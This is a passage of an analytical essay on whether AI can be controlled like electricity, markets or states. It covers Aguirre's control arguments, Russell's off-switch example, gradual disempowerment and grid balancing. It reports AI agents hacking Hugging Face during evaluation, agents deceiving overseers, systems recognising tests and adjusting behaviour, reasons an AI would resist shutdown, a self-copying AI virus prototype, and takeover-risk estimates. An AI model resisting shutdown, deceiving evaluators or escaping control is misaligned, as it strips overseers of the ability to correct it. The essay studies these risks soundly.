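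They also argued that forecasting, unlike chess, gives little advantage to raw computing speed. de Neufville disagrees in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He is a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with an AI forecasting company. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can work through historical precedents where a person has to fall back on judgement. Cost may matter more than accuracy. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. A government or company that can afford ten thousand decent forecasts a day gains power over one that can afford ten, even if no single forecast is better than a person's.

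The second prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is much harder to score because a fair test would require persuading people to do things that really harm them, whereas an election produces a result without anyone running a test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an existing study in which some participants only reported their beliefs and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Evidence that chatbots can change opinions, however strong, therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. The cases of "AI psychosis" that the 2025 guide mentions as a harm from flattering chatbots don't settle it either. They show that a chatbot can hurt someone without trying to persuade them of anything, but they don't compare it with a skilled human manipulator.

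### Trouble before anyone adopted it

The events of 2026 did more damage to another part of the argument. The 2025 guide located AI's risks in its deployment rather than its development, and so treated the speed of capability growth as less of a concern. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while they were still under evaluation. No customer had to adopt the agents first, so slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks offered no protection.

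Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. They now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and will stay manageable only with enough investment. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies run themselves. They still think an extra dollar does more good if it goes to control rather than alignment.

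They also maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This supports their view that the technology can be controlled, but it weakens their view that institutions will control it, because OpenAI had both the means and a strong commercial reason to contain its agents and failed to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour came to light and caused a public outcry while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. But a warning that depends on agents being bad at hiding their behaviour becomes less reliable as agents improve.

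Other critics question whether people will stay in charge because controlling AI will become a large part of their jobs. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, and sees no reason why that should exclude managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of control methods includes simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones, so machines would do some of this work even under their plan. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan, in an interview, seemed to describe a future in which chief executives defer to AI on most big decisions. The guide responds to complaints about the word "normal" by saying that it never meant mundane. That addresses the title, but an executive who defers on most big decisions seems to have about as little control as the clerk who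 approves payments without reading them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree on some points with opponents who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), both sides agreed that AI would behave mostly like a normal tool until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can. They also expected that, until at least 2029, AI would remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability.

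They disagree about what happens if AI begins to improve itself, which Alexander regards as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the 2025 guide that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws, organisations and the need for real-world experiments. They admitted in a footnote, however, that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did begin to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he gave self-improvement as his example.

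The disagreement already affects policy. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, sympathetically summarises an argument by Narayanan and Kapoor that anything people do now to prepare for a distant superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society resilient, including, with some caution, the release of open models, which spreads power among more companies and gives defenders better tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control and advise governments to be ready to change course, though that would come too late for models already released.

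## The view that advanced AI is different in kind

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks it is in a class of its own. He argues that most technologies are controllable because of how they are built. If a toaster burns the bread, it has malfunctioned and someone can fix it. Engineers specify what ordinary software should do, but not how a trained AI system should reach its goal. The executive summary of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives this as the reason AI is so powerful and so hard to predict or explain.

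Aguirre therefore rejects the claim's second premise, that AI is another system of the same sort. He makes his fullest case in *Control Inversion* (2025), where he argues that a superintelligence would absorb power from the people who built it instead of giving them more.

He thinks meaningful control of an AI system requires five properties. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order its drugs. The system has comprehensibility if the chief pharmacist can find out why it changed insulin suppliers. Goal modification means it will value reliable delivery over price if she tells it to. It has behavioural boundaries if it never buys from an unlicensed seller, however cheap. Decision override lets her cancel a single order, and emergency shutdown lets her stop the whole system.

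Aguirre's five tests are demanding. Markets fail at least two of them, because nobody can give a stock market a new goal or fully explain why prices fell on a given day. Someone who believes that nobody ever controlled markets could cite Aguirre in support. Aguirre needs to show that losing the properties he tests for would be much worse with AI, and he offers three arguments.

### A contest with the thing controlled

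Aguirre first argues that controlling a superintelligence would be a contest, which people would lose because the superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy. The worry is old. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, asking whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature".

Ordinary machines such as dishwashers don't compete with people, so proponents of this view have to explain why an AI system would. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known explanation in *Human Compatible* (2019). In his example, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death and hasn't been told to protect itself, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. If it plans well enough, it will treat the off switch as an obstacle. The same reasoning applies to almost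 any other goal.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets out a more general version of this argument. Some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money, computing power and influence help with most goals, so many of these systems will seek them, and they may keep seeking more because having more usually helps further. The alignment researcher Max Harms argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that even the goal of making the world good gives an AI reasons to resist shutdown.

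A reason to resist shutdown is not always decisive. A robot sent to fetch coffee loses little by allowing itself to be switched off if resistance would probably fail or another robot will fetch the coffee anyway. A chess program never resists, because its calculations cover only the board. Bales adds that training might instil rules against harmful methods, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. The argument therefore applies to systems that can plan, know about the off switch and can interfere with it.

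Russell also suggested a remedy, which is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. In his example, a robot can book a hotel for its owner. Given its information, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth +10 on average. The robot could instead let her decide first, knowing that she may switch it off. There is a 40 per cent chance that the booking is bad for her, in which case she switches the robot off and the result is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is good, with an average value of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch working. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants, and shrinks if she often presses the switch by mistake.

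Two difficulties remain even if a system accepts correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a correctable superintelligence would be accepting constraints it could overcome. It might keep accepting them because it valued people's trust, but people would depend on that choice. According to *Human Control* (2023), an obedient system could also avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that a careful person would never order it.

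A capable AI system could plan around an obstacle, deceive the people watching it and copy itself to other computers. When a power line fails, current flows along other lines and may overload them, but this is not an attempt to defeat the engineers. Markets contain plenty of people who plan and deceive, but a market as a whole does not hide from its regulator. Copies of an AI system could also pool what they learn almost instantly, a difference that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stresses in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

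### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument assumes there is no contest between humans and AI. He thinks that even if a superintelligence had exactly the right goals, the gap in speed and complexity between it and humans would make human control impossible or meaningless.

He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose company operates fifty times faster than she does. During her eight-hour working day, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. If its staff are software and never stop, it does another ten weeks of work while she sleeps.

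Suppose the chief executive of an ordinary company has twenty decisions to make a day, and the chief executive of this one has a thousand. She can give each decision 29 seconds, or she can spend 24 minutes on each of twenty and leave the other 980 to her staff.

She can still decide matters that change slowly, such as whether the company makes medicines or weapons, how much it may borrow, and whether it should exist. When a decision depends on recent events, such as whether to cut a price or how to reply to a rival, she can only approve what her staff have chosen. By the time she sees a contract, its terms may rest on forty earlier decisions that she never saw, and rejecting it would mean undoing all of them. Her staff also summarize the large questions for her, so whoever drafts the options has much influence over her answer.

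Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning staff in this company find ways around her without having to rebel, because the company can't run in real time while it waits for her. He found the analogy "quite persuasive".

The figure of fifty is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one for some desk work. De Neufville said that a model could do a week of his research in half an hour, which is a speed-up of about eighty times. But a company also has to wait for customers, courts and construction. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would need physical experiments, and that important ones take months or years, so the growth in its abilities would be a slow-motion explosion. Compulsory authorisations would slow it further. If so, the chief executive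 would keep real authority over factories and drug trials but lose most of it over trading and software. The same paper concedes that its safeguards would fail if an agent got around them before anyone could respond.

Aguirre's argument about complexity relies on Ashby's law, which says that varied disturbances require varied responses. In an earlier essay he compared a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and wrote that the impossibility of such control "approaches a mathematical fact". That goes too far, and he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. Ashby's law is about the disturbances that threaten a particular goal, so a controller doesn't have to match everything the system can do. A General Motors shareholder who wants only a dividend, for example, can ignore how the gearboxes work. But the law does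 support the weaker conclusion that if a system can upset a goal in more ways, the people overseeing it need more ways to notice and respond.

Aguirre allows one exception. In theory, developers could build a controllable superintelligence by formally verifying each system and expanding its abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

### Pressure to hand over decisions

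The third argument is that competition pushes the people building and using AI to gradually hand over control. A general who waits to understand each of an AI's recommendations may lose to one who doesn't, much as a firm that approves every payment may lose to one that skips that step. Because the AI's advice is usually good, approving it becomes a habit.

Developers say they face similar pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint, because they don't believe they can safely slow down alone. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence.

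This pressure is real, but it is the weakest evidence that AI is different in kind, because competition also shaped older technologies. Aguirre himself warns that people could end up no more able to turn off the AI systems in charge than they can turn off oil companies, social media, the internet or capitalism. He therefore accepts something close to the claim's first premise but draws the opposite lesson, that if people can't switch off the systems they already have, they should be very careful about adding one that plans.

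### What exists now

Some of the claimed differences already describe present systems, while others are predictions about a superintelligence.

| Claimed difference | Present systems | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully explain its decisions | True of today's models | Probably harder still |
| It plans around obstacles | Agents do so within a task | Could plan against attempts to stop it |
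| It deceives people | Some agents have done so | Could do so without anyone noticing |
| It copies itself | A research prototype has done so | Could spread faster than people could remove it |
| It works faster than its overseers | True of many computer tasks | True of nearly all intellectual work |

The prototype is a computer virus that uses an AI model to break into machines, then runs the model on their processors to work out how to infect more. Clark describes it as self-sustaining in *Import AI 467*. The prototype shows that copying is technically possible, but the researchers built it for that purpose, so it is not evidence that an AI system would decide to spread.

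Present systems already strain some ordinary safeguards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several interact, and that operators can't always undo what an agent has done. These problems are serious, but they are far from making control essentially unattainable, which Aguirre concludes only about superintelligence. Bales similarly finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment, such as humanity losing all influence over the shape of civilisation, would require AI to gain extreme power. He considers the case for expecting that speculative.

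Some prominent researchers think the wait may be short. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems control what happens on Earth and even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

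On a podcast that Constantin (2026) covers in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he later said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. This is compatible with his earlier estimate for a longer period, because he expects much of the risk to come after the first year. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen, and his advice to slow down immediately is more credible because it runs against OpenAI's commercial interests. Still, these are one expert's judgements, and others disagree. Bales quotes Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, calling the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", although LeCun said so in 2023, when AI was far weaker.

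Christiano also explained why stopping such a system would be unlike stopping a machine. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting aims off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Engineers restoring power after a storm don't face this problem, because a storm can't persuade people to oppose the repairs.

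Hinton, who hosts the lectures, told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton compared human supervision to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison leaves out that people build AI systems and can test many copies before deploying one. This advantage may not be enough, because Christiano said in his lectures that AI systems can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

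### Doubts about the argument

"Superintelligence" is vague. People's abilities vary and intelligence has many parts, so there is no single human level for AI to pass. Aguirre agrees, and prefers to ask whether a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. That is clearer, but any definition can assume what the argument is supposed to show. If a superintelligence by definition outdoes people at everything, then it also outdoes them at escaping control, whether or not any real machine could. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be that far ahead of people at most real tasks.

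The argument does not depend on the word, however. A system that wrote mediocre poetry but was far better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion would still be hard to stop. Researchers can test for each of those abilities separately, so the disagreement is at least partly about things they can measure.

A more practical objection is that people will have AI to help them too. The slow chief executive could use fast AI assistants to read the thousand decisions and flag the twenty that matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends something similar, AI forecasting tools that help people see the long-term consequences of a decision before they consent to it. Roman Yampolskiy replies in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the slower human partner would eventually drop out because they would have nothing of value to contribute. Aguirre returns to his fern example, supposing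 that the fern wins over a first-grader, who persuades a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only if its managers happen to care about ferns.

The assistants don't have to resemble the system they watch, and these replies are weaker if they don't. A program that only compares payments with invoices has no plans of its own, and a system trying to cheat would have to get past several such checks at once. Assistants like these could probably help people control systems somewhat more capable than themselves. With a much more capable system, the chief executive would be relying on assistants whose work she couldn't check, and she would keep control only as long as they were reliable.

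Aguirre's demand that AI be comprehensible is easier to dispute, because a rider can control a horse without knowing how its brain works. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as separate abilities, and defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when the other two fail. On that definition, control matters most for systems that people don't understand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that safeguards like those Narayanan and Kapoor list can constrain a system without anyone approving each action it takes.

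This objection is largely right, but people still have to know when to intervene. A rider can feel a horse bolt, whereas an AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test gives no such warning. Even a clear warning won't help much if people depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.

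## The view that older systems stayed in line because they needed people

People rely on markets and governments, but those systems have also always relied on people to do the work, pay the taxes and buy the products. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this gave people influence even over systems that nobody was steering. On their view, AI is new even if no one ever controlled markets or states, because AI could do the work that these systems have needed people to do.

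Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a superintelligence, or an AI that plots against anyone. The argument for it consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting, and also implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
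4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
6. If the systems all drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

### Influence that nobody had to exercise

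People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies or turn down jobs in industries they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think people's implicit influence matters more, although it is harder to notice because it has never been absent. For example, a café opens at seven because people want coffee before work and will pay for it, not because anyone campaigned for early coffee. Those customers have money mainly because somebody pays them to work. The café also needs a barista, a roaster and some farmers, who want to be paid too.

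In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. People in the US economy therefore mostly make things for other people. The percentages overlap because they come from two ways of dividing the same GDP, by what it is spent on and by who earns it.

States depend on people too, as a failed coup in Germany showed in 1920. On 13 March, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The regular army would not fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. But a general strike stopped the trams and cut off electricity and water, most senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Neither the elected government nor Kapp could rule without the cooperation of thousands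 of people. If software had run the power stations, the ministries and the bank, the outcome would have depended on whose orders the software followed.

### Economy, state and culture

Suppose an insurance company employs a thousand claims handlers. A rival replaces its own handlers with AI and cuts its prices, so the insurer has to do the same. Its handlers can no longer threaten to strike. They also have less to spend, so local shops start looking for richer customers, and businesses no longer worry about a boycott by people with little money. The insurer then lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, because AI decides faster. Young people don't expect insurance jobs to last, so they stop training for them before AI can do all of the work.

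Kulveit and colleagues, like Barnett, think AI may differ from earlier machines by leaving people with no other work to move into. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. If the model is right, rising wages in the early years don't mean that wages will stay high.

In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or benefits but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

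Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and administer the state. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and his coauthors build on Tilly's work. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI produces most of the wealth, tax revenue no longer depends on citizens' skills. Automated police won't disobey an order out of sympathy with a crowd unless someone builds them to, and surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts. AI may also draft and interpret laws that are too complicated for citizens to use without its help.

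States that live off oil partly show what can happen when a system needs people less. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income is more like rent than tax. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a government with oil money can use it to keep elites and the army loyal. The citizens may still be comfortable. Qatar, for instance, gives its citizens free health care, but they can't vote out the emir.

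Norway complicates the comparison. It was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. One country doesn't prove much, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing citizens' work. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and police. AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers, so the comparison with oil may understate the problem.

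The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to depend on people to spread them, which limited how much an idea could harm its believers. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today, partly because they had no children to raise in the faith. An idea that AI systems write, recommend and repeat to one another has no such limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may have lasted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

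People could still try to guide culture through teaching and criticism, but these take time. AI could test thousands of versions of a message on people before schools or parents had learned to recognise the first.

People might use one system to repair another. If wages disappear, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, much as Mechanize expects. Citizens would then depend on the state for income when it no longer needed them for revenue.

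### Owners and voters

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the capital. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own the companies and machines. They can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Davidson also sees no reason for competition to favour an AI that owns property over one that makes money for its owner. People with money would also still decide which cultural products sell.

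Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that owning capital is enough to keep power when an economy is changing fast. English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Much of the growth came from factories and railways, and owning farmland didn't give anyone a share in those.

Even small losses of ownership add up. Suppose people start out owning the whole economy, and each time it doubles in size, AI-run businesses with no human owner take over a tenth of people's remaining share. After seven doublings, people own 48 per cent of the economy. It is then 128 times larger, so they are about 61 times richer, but they no longer own most of it.

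But the landowners lost out to other people, who had a legal right to own factories and keep the profits. AI systems have no such right unless lawmakers create one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a new kind of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", but even an A-corp has a human owner. As long as the law requires a human owner, the history of the landowners suggests that today's rich may lose out to newly rich people rather than to machines.

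Still, people can own a company without controlling it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI's strategy, after which the share price plunges because the AI's strategy was far better. The board can legally overrule the AI again, but its shareholders probably won't let it. Davidson's point about culture has a similar weakness. Buyers decide what sells, but culture shapes what they want, and AI may produce most of the culture.

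Losing their assets also hurts people who live on dividends more than people who work. A nurse who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a shareholder whose skills nobody needs is ruined if a government or a fraudster takes his shares.

Davidson accepts that most people would lose influence, and he expects power to concentrate in a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power to technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That answers the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a former claims handler who owns no shares would still lose her influence, whether to a machine or to the insurer's owners.

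*How to Count AIs* responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are an encouraging example. Most do no paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners turn out to vote. But pensioners also have children who work, and workers expect to need pensions themselves. There has not yet been a democracy in which hardly any voters work.

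Votes also count only if officials and soldiers obey the winner. Germany already had an elected government in 1920, and it took a strike to restore that government to power. Most democracies never face this, and law and habit might be enough to keep elections meaningful without the threat of a strike. Evidence from the oil states can't settle this question, because many of them never had strong elections to begin with.

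### What the argument needs

Most people would lose their leverage only if AI replaced nearly all human work, including physical work and policing. If power station workers are the last people who can't be replaced, they will have a great deal of leverage, as they did in Berlin, but they may not use it on behalf of everyone else.

The argument also requires that dependence kept the older systems in line, and the evidence for this is mixed. Plantations in the American South depended completely on enslaved people's labour and did not serve their interests at all. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things, but say people kept some influence and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. But American slavery lasted more than two centuries and ended because of a war. So a system's need for people protects them only if they can safely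 withhold what it needs. Laws against forced labour, the right to strike and the right to quit were probably as important as the dependence itself.

Gradual disempowerment also requires that resistance fails. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that would slow the decline. They show a society sliding into catastrophe with no serious opposition, when real societies are full of conflict. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives. His objection is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and strikes work best while employers still need the strikers' labor.

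For the same reason, Davidson's advice to leave much of the problem until later is risky. He argues that gradual change gives people time to understand it, and that AI will help them respond. But if people's control over a system depends on the system needing them, they will have less leverage by the time they understand the problem.

Davidson also thinks the argument works only if AI is misaligned by a particular amount. If AI were fully aligned, it would warn people, and if it were badly misaligned, it might simply seize power. He doubts that a level of misalignment in between would last, because people would have huge numbers of AI systems working to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift even while each AI system follows its instructions. An AI that faithfully raises money for a tax office, for example, may have no instructions about whether taxpayers keep a say in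 government.

That is plausible for citizens, but less so for presidents and chief executives, who could ask an honest AI where things were heading. Davidson points out that only a few governments and companies would need to agree to stop. They might fail, since the AI companies already say they can't safely slow down alone, but it is hard to see why the most powerful people in the world would let themselves gradually become helpless after a clear warning. The argument therefore explains how most people could lose influence more convincingly than how everyone could.

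### Jobs and pay in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues call labour's share of American GDP remarkably stable for over a century, but the official series for American business, which uses a narrower measure, has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 and down from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The share fell again in the third quarter (FRED, *Business Sector*, 2026).

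AI can't explain most of the decline, which began decades before chatbots. GDN Online attributes it partly to weaker unions and globalisation. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom.

Labour's share is also a poor measure of political influence. When it peaked in 1960, Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. By 2000 it was lower, and far more Americans could vote. This is some evidence against a close link between what people earn as workers and how much political influence they have. But the argument is mainly about what happens as the share approaches zero, and American workers still receive more than half.

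The most detailed recent evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

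Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers with their tasks.

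Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT was released, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it grew from 15 per cent to 19 per cent in about a year.

Other studies disagree with one another. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined Danish records up to 2024 and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects much smaller productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, employers will have less reason to replace people.

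None of this shows that workers as a whole have lost leverage. The American findings fit an early stage of gradual disempowerment, but they would also fit a change that hurts beginners and then stops. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, the trend may be hard to resist, because people who were never hired can't go on strike, and there is no mass dismissal for unions or voters to protest against. Companies that hire few beginners will also have fewer experienced workers later.

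The change might not show up in job counts at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. A claims handler on such a team may sign whatever the AI drafts. She still has a job, pays taxes and spends her wages, so the statistics look healthy. But she may not know which drafts she should refuse, whereas the officials who defied Kapp knew what he was asking them to do.

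## How far society controls the electric grid

Of the three older systems, the grid comes closest to having someone in charge. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, has 40 members in 36 countries, and its members together run the largest interconnected grid in the world (ENTSO-E, 2026). Their engineers watch it day and night and have a legal duty to keep it running.

### Fifty cycles a second

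The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. This balance affects the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe is normally 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If customers use more than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected network.

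Operators do most of the balancing of supply and demand in advance, through dispatch. They forecast demand, and markets and control rooms decide which stations will run in each hour or quarter-hour. Automatic reserves, such as power stations and batteries that change their output within seconds, correct the errors. Until the reserves act, the inertia of turbines and generators, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes, slows the change in frequency. As these machines slow down, they give up some of their rotational energy. As a last resort, relays cut off customers.

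Suppose a grid is generating 30 gigawatts (GW) at 50 Hz, and its spinning machines store enough energy to supply that output for five seconds, or 150 gigawatt-seconds. A station producing 1.5 GW then fails. The frequency falls at a rate equal to the missing power times the frequency, divided by twice the stored energy:

1.5 × 50 / (2 × 5 × 30) = 0.25 Hz per second

The factor of 2 arises because the energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so a machine that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy. Without any response, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in four seconds.

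In continental Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires automatic disconnection to start at that level. The first step cuts 5 per cent of a country's load. In this example that is 1.5 GW, which equals the missing power, so the fall in frequency would stop. After a bigger loss, more steps would follow, up to 45 per cent of the load at 48 Hz.

These numbers are close to what Nordic operators plan for. According to the Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), the operators must keep the frequency at or above 49 Hz even after the largest sudden loss they plan for, that of a Swedish reactor producing 1.45 GW. Their ordinary reserves can do this when the machines store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The machines store less when wind farms and imports replace heavy turbines, so the operators forecast the stored energy a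 week ahead and buy faster reserves for the low periods. At 100 gigawatt-seconds, about 0.3 GW of fast reserve is enough. The operators can also tell the largest units to produce less.

Bigger grids are steadier. Continental Europe plans for a sudden loss of 3 GW, according to ENTSO-E. ENTSO-E's *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage* reports that when a link exporting 1 GW to Britain failed, the frequency on the continent rose by at most 0.017 Hz per second.

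Operators can also pay customers to stop using power before resorting to forced cuts. *Red Eléctrica para a la industria por décima vez* (Roca, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had called on factories under this arrangement ten times that year.

On an ordinary day, the grid is controlled in Chin and colleagues' sense, with a clear goal and a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that nearly always works. The claim that nobody controls the grid therefore can't apply to its everyday operation.

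### The Iberian blackout

All these defences deal with a mismatch between supply and demand, but the problem in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines. Generators help to steady the voltage by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

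ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected grid operators, investigated the blackout. According to the panel's 472-page final report, summarised in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, power twice began to swing back and forth across the network in the half hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This lightened the load on the lines, so voltages rose but stayed within limits.

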